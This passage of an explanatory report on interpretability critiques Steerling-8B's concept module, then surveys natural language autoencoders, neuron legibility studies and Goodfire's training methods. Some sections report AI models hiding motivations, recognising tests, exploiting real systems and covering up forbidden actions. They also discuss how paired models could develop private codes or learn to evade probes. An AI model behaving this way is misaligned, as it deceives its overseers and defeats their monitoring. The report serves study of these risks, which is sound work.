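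Madsen and colleagues also say that the module avoids superposition because every concept has its own embedding. However, it has 134,928 embeddings in 4,096 dimensions, so they must overlap. The final model limits the interference by using at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts at a time. Even so, subtracting a concept for academic and commercial publishing made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely, because their output weights pointed away from the concept. The researchers had to add a rule that suppression can only lower a word's score.

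### What the losses reward

Training combines four losses. The language modelling loss rewards the model for filling in hidden tokens correctly. The concept loss rewards it for detecting the labelled concepts. The labels apply to whole passages, so the model combines its activations for concept c at each hidden token t into a single probability:

1 − Π (1 − activation of c at token t)

A single high activation is enough to make the passage likely to contain the concept. With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, for example, the probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 ≈ 0.93.

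The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to match what remains of h after subtracting the embeddings of the correct known concepts, which shrinks the residual. The independence loss penalises covariance between the known and unknown parts, so that the unknown concepts don't duplicate the library. These two losses adjust only the module's unknown part, while the transformer underneath learns from the other two losses.

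The language modelling loss also encourages leakage, since an activation of 0.85 instead of 0.95 could help predict a word. Madsen and colleagues therefore replaced the known part with one built from the correct labels, always at the start of pretraining and about half the time later on. In a test with a smaller model, reducing the replacement rate to zero left capability unchanged, but the match between the concepts' embeddings and their names levelled off near 2.6 out of 5 instead of reaching 3.7.

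After pretraining, they ran a shorter mid-training stage that phased out the correct labels completely, because a model in use has no labels to rely on. From then on, the concept loss was the main protection against leakage. None of their four interpretability measures tests for leakage directly.

### Four measures of interpretability

Madsen and colleagues measured these four properties in many small models and used the results to predict the values for Steerling-8B. They made one set of predictions from total training compute alone, and another from the number of parameters and the amount of training text as separate inputs.

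| Measure | Better if | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and data | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (0 to 1) | higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment (1 to 5) | higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

All four improved with compute in the small models. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that concept detection and independence depend mostly on the number of parameters, while alignment depends mostly on the amount of text. The company presents these results as evidence against the common expectation that larger models are harder to understand.

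That reading is too generous, because larger models usually get better at whatever training rewards. Training directly minimised the first two measures, and both the reconstruction loss and dropping parts of the residual increase the third.

The concept loss is also hard to interpret, because almost every concept is absent from any given passage. In one test, the labelling network assigned about eight concepts per passage. At that rate, a model that ignored the text and gave all 33,732 concepts the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0023. Steerling-8B's loss, rounded to 0.002, may be only slightly better. The model may still rank concepts well, but we can't tell from this loss. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) used a ranking measure in an earlier post, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, and found that detection stayed flat as models grew.

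Independence was better than predicted from compute, the comparison Madsen and colleagues emphasise, but worse than predicted by another fit that explained the small models better. The measure of independence also depends on the size of the numbers, so halving the known part everywhere would cut the measure to a quarter without making that part any more independent of the rest.

Concept contribution is the figure most likely to mislead. For each word, it is

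(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

where each term is that part's contribution to the logit. A value of 0.876 does not mean that named concepts account for 88% of a prediction, because it includes the unknown concepts, which someone still has to interpret afterwards. The known share could be large or tiny. Absolute values also hide cancellation. If the known concepts add 5 to a score, the unknown ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the contribution is 10/11, or 0.91, even though the residual alone accounts for the final score.

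Alignment, which is how well a concept's name and description match the words its embedding promotes most, is better evidence. A language model rated the match, with a 4 meaning that the words mostly represent the concept. No pretraining loss rewarded alignment, yet the score had reached 3.73 by the end of pretraining. So the embeddings seem to have roughly the meanings their names suggest, at least in their effect on the output. The score does not measure whether the concepts are active at the right times.

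### Is the cost small and fixed?

To measure how much the concept module worsens performance, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models. Two predicted the next token and two used diffusion, and one family in each pair had the module. For each compute budget, they trained several sizes of model and estimated which size would give the lowest loss. They then fitted power laws relating the best size and the lowest loss to compute. A separate fit estimated the loss floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The table gives 90% intervals in brackets where available.

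| Family | Exponent for best size | Exponent for loss | Loss floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.686 | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

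Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module causes a small, fixed shift and not a penalty that grows with scale. But the shift is in the exponents, so the gap between models with and without the module changes with scale, here in favour of the concept models. With 1,000 times more compute, the loss of the diffusion models with concepts would fall by an extra factor of 1000^0.019, or about 1.14. The loss floors are lower with concepts too. Taken literally, these figures imply that a model with the module would eventually outperform one without it.

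Madsen and colleagues give a more likely explanation themselves. The library is the same size in every model, so the module holds 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and only about 4% in Steerling-8B. This makes the smallest concept models perform badly, so the later improvement looks steeper. The fits may therefore mostly reflect the module's shrinking share of the parameters, and they provide little evidence about how much the module hurts a large model's performance.

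Madsen and colleagues list compute budgets for these fits from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, though they describe the study as covering three orders of magnitude. The budgets for models with and without concepts overlap only between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², almost 250 times the largest of these budgets. The fit for models with concepts predicted its loss fairly well, at 2.61 compared with an actual 2.72, but Madsen and colleagues do not report an 8-billion-parameter model without concepts for comparison.

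They compare Steerling-8B instead with six open models of similar size, which they say used 2 to 16 times more compute. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks and the others averaged 57.8%, a relative gap of about 11%. It scored higher than the two weakest, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, but would be slightly behind both without GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The gap was larger after instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests. On a somewhat different set of tests, Steerling-8B then averaged 33.6% and five comparable models averaged 45.4%.

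These models differ from Steerling-8B in their data and training, so the gaps could be larger or smaller than the penalty from the module itself. That penalty is probably modest, and certainly far smaller than the 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute for weight-sparse models. But this is partly because the residual lets information reach the output without passing through any concept.

Madsen and colleagues tested removing the residual from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. The loss was higher from the start of training. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings where guessing gives 25%, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, and they decided to keep the residual.

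This fits poorly with the 2025 post in which Ismail and colleagues described interpretability as a "fixed tax" for a design without a residual. A later change may partly explain the difference. To save memory, the newer design compresses the unknown concepts' embeddings to span only 256 directions, so the known concepts or the residual must represent much of the hidden state.

### When steering failed

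Pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens took about three weeks on 320 graphics processors. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, peaked around the midpoint and then fell by about a quarter. Madsen and colleagues blame the drop on their schedule for hiding tokens, which hid more of the text as training went on, up to about 80%, and left the model little context to learn from. The known and unknown concepts also became more entangled in the final third of training, and the model was poor at mathematics and code.

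The most revealing problem was that steering the model with its own concepts was unreliable. The researchers steered it by adding a concept's embedding to the hidden state in several transformer layers. For roughly a third of the less common concepts, no amount of steering activated the concept in the module.

The researchers then mid-trained the model on 150 billion tokens. They hid tokens at uniformly random rates, added mathematics and code, and dropped more of the residual. They also taught the model to respond to steering in four short phases, in which they injected a concept and rewarded the model for activating it in the module and for giving more probability to words typical of that concept. The model's score rose from 29.8% to 46.4% on MMLU and from 14.0% to 44.4% on GSM8K.

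The table shows how well steering worked for 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model rated the text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and on how well it read. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
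| Pretrained, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering improved, but its combined score only matched the score from describing the concept in the pretrained model's prompt. In a separate test, ordinary mid-training raised the combined score to 1.09 and the steering phases raised it to 1.19, with almost no effect on other benchmarks.

The initial failure matters for legibility because the researchers knew what the concepts meant and where their embeddings were. That knowledge let them predict the effect of changing an activation inside the module, but not the effect of adding the same embedding further down. The layers there evidently did not respond to these directions the way the module did until the researchers trained them to.

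### The layers below the module

Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable. Their guarantee covers particular questions, such as how much a concept added to a word's score. The 32 layers that compute the hidden state are still an ordinary transformer, so they can still tangle features as described in the first section.

This limitation is serious because the library focuses on topics. If the model completes "12 × 7 =" with "84", a concept for arithmetic may help explain why it wrote a number, but not why the number was 84. The multiplication happens in the layers below, and the result could reach the output through the unknown concepts, the residual, or leakage in a known concept.

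A short post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, makes the related objection that training a model's activations to match labelled concepts could make the model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. This is wrong about the final step, because the concepts' contributions are part of the score. But the worry is fair for the decision itself, which the model may already have made before it reaches the module.

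No independent group seems to have tested the system yet. Guide Labs has released the model, so outsiders could test it without training their own. They could round the known activations to yes or no, remove the unknown part and the residual in turn, and measure how much worse the predictions become after each change. The rounding would give a rough idea of how much the model relies on fine differences in the activations, which could carry leaked information. Removing the other parts would show how well the model predicts from the named concepts alone, which the figure of 0.876 does not establish.

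## Reading a model that was trained without any such pressure

Most of the methods so far change the model that people want to understand, and many of them make it weaker or more expensive. Researchers can instead leave the model unchanged and build better tools for reading it. This doesn't reduce the model's capability, and it works on models that already exist.

### Natural language autoencoders

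Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that describes a model's activations in ordinary English. It uses three copies of the same language model. The target, which stays frozen, supplies an activation, the verbalizer writes a description of it, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone.

This is a signalling game in which the verbalizer, as speaker, describes an activation and the reconstructor, as listener, has to rebuild it from the description. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

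Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the researchers could not train the verbalizer on correct answers. According to Neuronpedia (2026), a website that hosts a public version of the tool, several earlier methods also turned activations into text. The main difference is that Anthropic trains a pair of models together, mostly without supervision.

When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet, for example, the descriptions showed it planning to end the line with "rabbit" before it wrote the word. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in the accompanying paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, that the descriptions became more informative during training, although the reward depended only on reconstruction.

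### Why the descriptions stay in English

Agents that start from scratch usually invent codes that people can't read, and the reconstruction reward doesn't prevent this. Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "rabbit" and "carrot" everywhere and the reconstructor learned to swap them back. The pair would rebuild every activation as well as before, but a person would misread the descriptions.

The descriptions probably stay readable because both models already know English. The reconstructor starts out associating "rabbit" with rabbits, so the verbalizer does best by using the word in its normal sense. If only one model changed the meaning of a word, reconstruction would get worse.

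The writer and the reconstructor could still drift away from English together. A description of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to 200 × log₂(100,000), or about 3,300 bits. If sensible English carries about three bits per token, a normal description carries only about 600 bits. Long training could push the pair to use some of the spare capacity, for example by giving odd phrases or punctuation a meaning that only the reconstructor can decode.

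Some descriptions contain invented details. In one case, the verbalizer attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. This may have been a bad guess, but a false detail can also earn a reward if it moves the rebuilt activation in the right direction. One can check for a private code by having another model paraphrase the descriptions. If the reconstructor then does much worse, it was relying on something other than their ordinary meaning.

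### What the descriptions revealed

Anthropic tests its models in simulated situations, such as one where the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds material it could use to blackmail the engineer. Good behaviour in such a test is less reassuring if the model recognises that it is a test. Anthropic found descriptions indicating that the model suspected a test even when it had written nothing about it. They appeared in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, and on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. In real conversations, the figure was below 1%.

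The low rate in real conversations shows that the verbalizer doesn't write about tests indiscriminately. But benchmark problems often look artificial, and the verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might infer from an activation that the target was working on a test problem even if the target had not inferred this.

Anthropic also tested the descriptions in an auditing game, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motivation. The motivation led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips, and auditors had to work out what it was. Without access to the training data that caused the behaviour, auditors succeeded 12–15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools.

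This is a large improvement, but the auditors still failed at least 85% of the time. If attempts were independent, ten of them would include at least one correct answer 72–80% of the time, though the auditor would still have to recognise a correct one. Anthropic treats the game as a toy version of the problem.

People can check a description's claims about the text, but its claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods. Editing a description provides some causal evidence, because the reconstructor can turn the edited text back into an activation. Dubach notes in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that such edits changed the model's output in specific examples, but that the descriptions depend on which layer the tool reads.

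The edits meet part of the standard for legibility, since a person can change something and see whether the expected result follows. But they apply to a whole activation. A description can reveal that the model is planning to write "rabbit" without showing which neurons or weights produced the rhyme.

The tool also takes a lot of compute, because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation. At 300 tokens per activation, reading one layer throughout a 10,000-token transcript would take three million tokens. The Jacobian lens needs less compute, using a single linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model represents there. It can pick out the wrong concepts, but it can't generate a plausible, false explanation that connects them. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version of the lens that more reliably finds the intermediate concepts a model uses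 in its reasoning.

### Are ordinary neurons already legible?

These tools read whole activations because researchers had mostly given up on reading single neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata argues that they gave up too early. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and previously helped pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI.

Much of the early evidence for polysemantic neurons came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. One famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

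The network's last layer had seemed almost unreadable. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, but with the same size and training data, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Engineers had introduced these improvements to help deep layers learn better, so the result is evidence that changing how a network trains can make it more legible, even though Cammarata presents it as a reason to study networks as they are. The pressure towards legibility was accidental, and it apparently did not make the network less capable.

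Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had one neuron for many kinds of car where larger networks had several more specific ones, but they did not pack unrelated things into one neuron. This differs from the toy models of superposition in the first section, probably because the features there had nothing in common. A network with too few neurons can merge vans with sports cars and lose only the difference between them, but it cannot do this if all its features are unrelated.

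Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron whose two sides have unrelated meanings counts as two clean poles. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The two studies used different models, tools and criteria, so the increase doesn't measure how much neurons have changed.

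The main difficulty is deciding what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and compares it to a branch growing smaller branches. The history makes sense, but someone who knew only that the neuron detected "iy" could not have predicted that it would respond to "do it yourself". To predict the neuron's responses, the reader needs a list of the branches. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job and on how many weak activations one includes.

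### Testing the claim on more models

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested the idea more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small feedforward blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts raised the loss by only 2.9%.

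AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Tigges and colleagues used the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. This repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of what such a repair could achieve.
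- An agent wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy to pass. The description "American places" would pass for a neuron that detects mentions of Colorado, because random text seldom mentions American places. The other two tests are more convincing because the description must predict how strongly the neuron responds. But the simulation covered only strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues agree that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

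inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, asked whether the sparsity result holds elsewhere. This study measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. Both figures are far above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. The number of neurons needed also rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has roughly 35 times as many neurons. So a larger model may look sparser and still leave a reader with many more neurons to examine.

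*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. The paper reports a neuron that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated cases, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer. The neuron has the same effect in both, though it looks polysemantic to someone who sees only the texts that activate it. An automatic description based on its inputs did not mention "John".

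In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time. Recalling a fact usually involved many neurons, most of which represented something related to the fact. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. They generally did better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

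These findings are compatible with some superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the feedforward neurons. The residual stream needs compression more, and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, methods that make neurons sparse may target the part of a language model that least needs them.

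### What readable neurons leave unexplained

Cammarata's essay got an enthusiastic response, but several experts were unconvinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata concedes that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

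How neurons combine is likely to matter a great deal. A person could have an accurate description of every neuron and still not know how a few thousand of them together produce an answer. The evidence from Tigges and colleagues and from Shone and Dunlap suggests that individual neurons are legible much more often than researchers believed in 2023, but it doesn't answer Hilton's objection.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that researchers originally wanted to reverse-engineer language models in order to explain unexpected behaviour and anticipate more of it. This is a harder test than describing neurons on ordinary text. Unexpected behaviour often occurs in unusual situations, where a description based on common examples is most likely to be incomplete.

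### Anthropic's change of priorities

While Cammarata grew more optimistic about explaining networks in detail, Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from that goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now focuses on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

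The team had found complete explanations difficult, but Jack Lindsey also gives more urgent reasons. Models have targeted real people and systems with cyber exploits and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning (Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2), so people who read only the text may miss more.

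Tools that translate activations into text are useful for this work even if they leave most of the mechanism unexplained. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on them but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

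Lindsey's account doesn't refute Cammarata's, because a full explanation could be possible and still come too late to help with the models that companies are using now.

### Choosing what a model learns

Better reading tools could also influence training. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using them to see what a model is about to learn from each example, then letting it learn only part of that. The aim is to control what the model learns, whereas most earlier methods in this report tried to make its internals easier to read.

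In Goodfire's example, a model trained on many texts that solve simple mathematics problems in the style of a pirate gets better at mathematics but also starts to talk like a pirate. To separate these effects, Goodfire compares the gradient, the direction in which training would change the model's activations, with the features found by a sparse autoencoder. This gives a list of affected features with readable names, some for mathematics and others for pirate speech.

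Goodfire says that it doesn't work to delete the pirate direction from every update. Suppose two weights, x and y, make the model talk like a pirate with strength 3x + y. A training step of size s raises x by 3s and y by s, so the strength rises by 10s. If researchers have identified only x and block its changes, the strength still rises by s, so the model learns the habit through y at a tenth of the speed.

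Goodfire therefore looks for methods that change what training rewards or how it assigns changes, so that training doesn't push the model to work around them. Training a model to satisfy an interpretability tool can make the tool less trustworthy. Dubach worries that this would happen if developers rewarded models for activations with harmless-looking descriptions.

To reduce false statements, Goodfire trained a model with rewards from a probe, a small classifier that reads activations. The probe read a frozen copy of the model, not the model in training, so the model could not earn a reward just by rearranging its own activations. The model might still, however, learn to write false statements that the probe missed. Goodfire reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect false statements in the trained model itself.

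Goodfire also suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. This helps only if the two sets fail in different ways. A probe and a natural language autoencoder that read the same layer could both miss information that the model had moved elsewhere.
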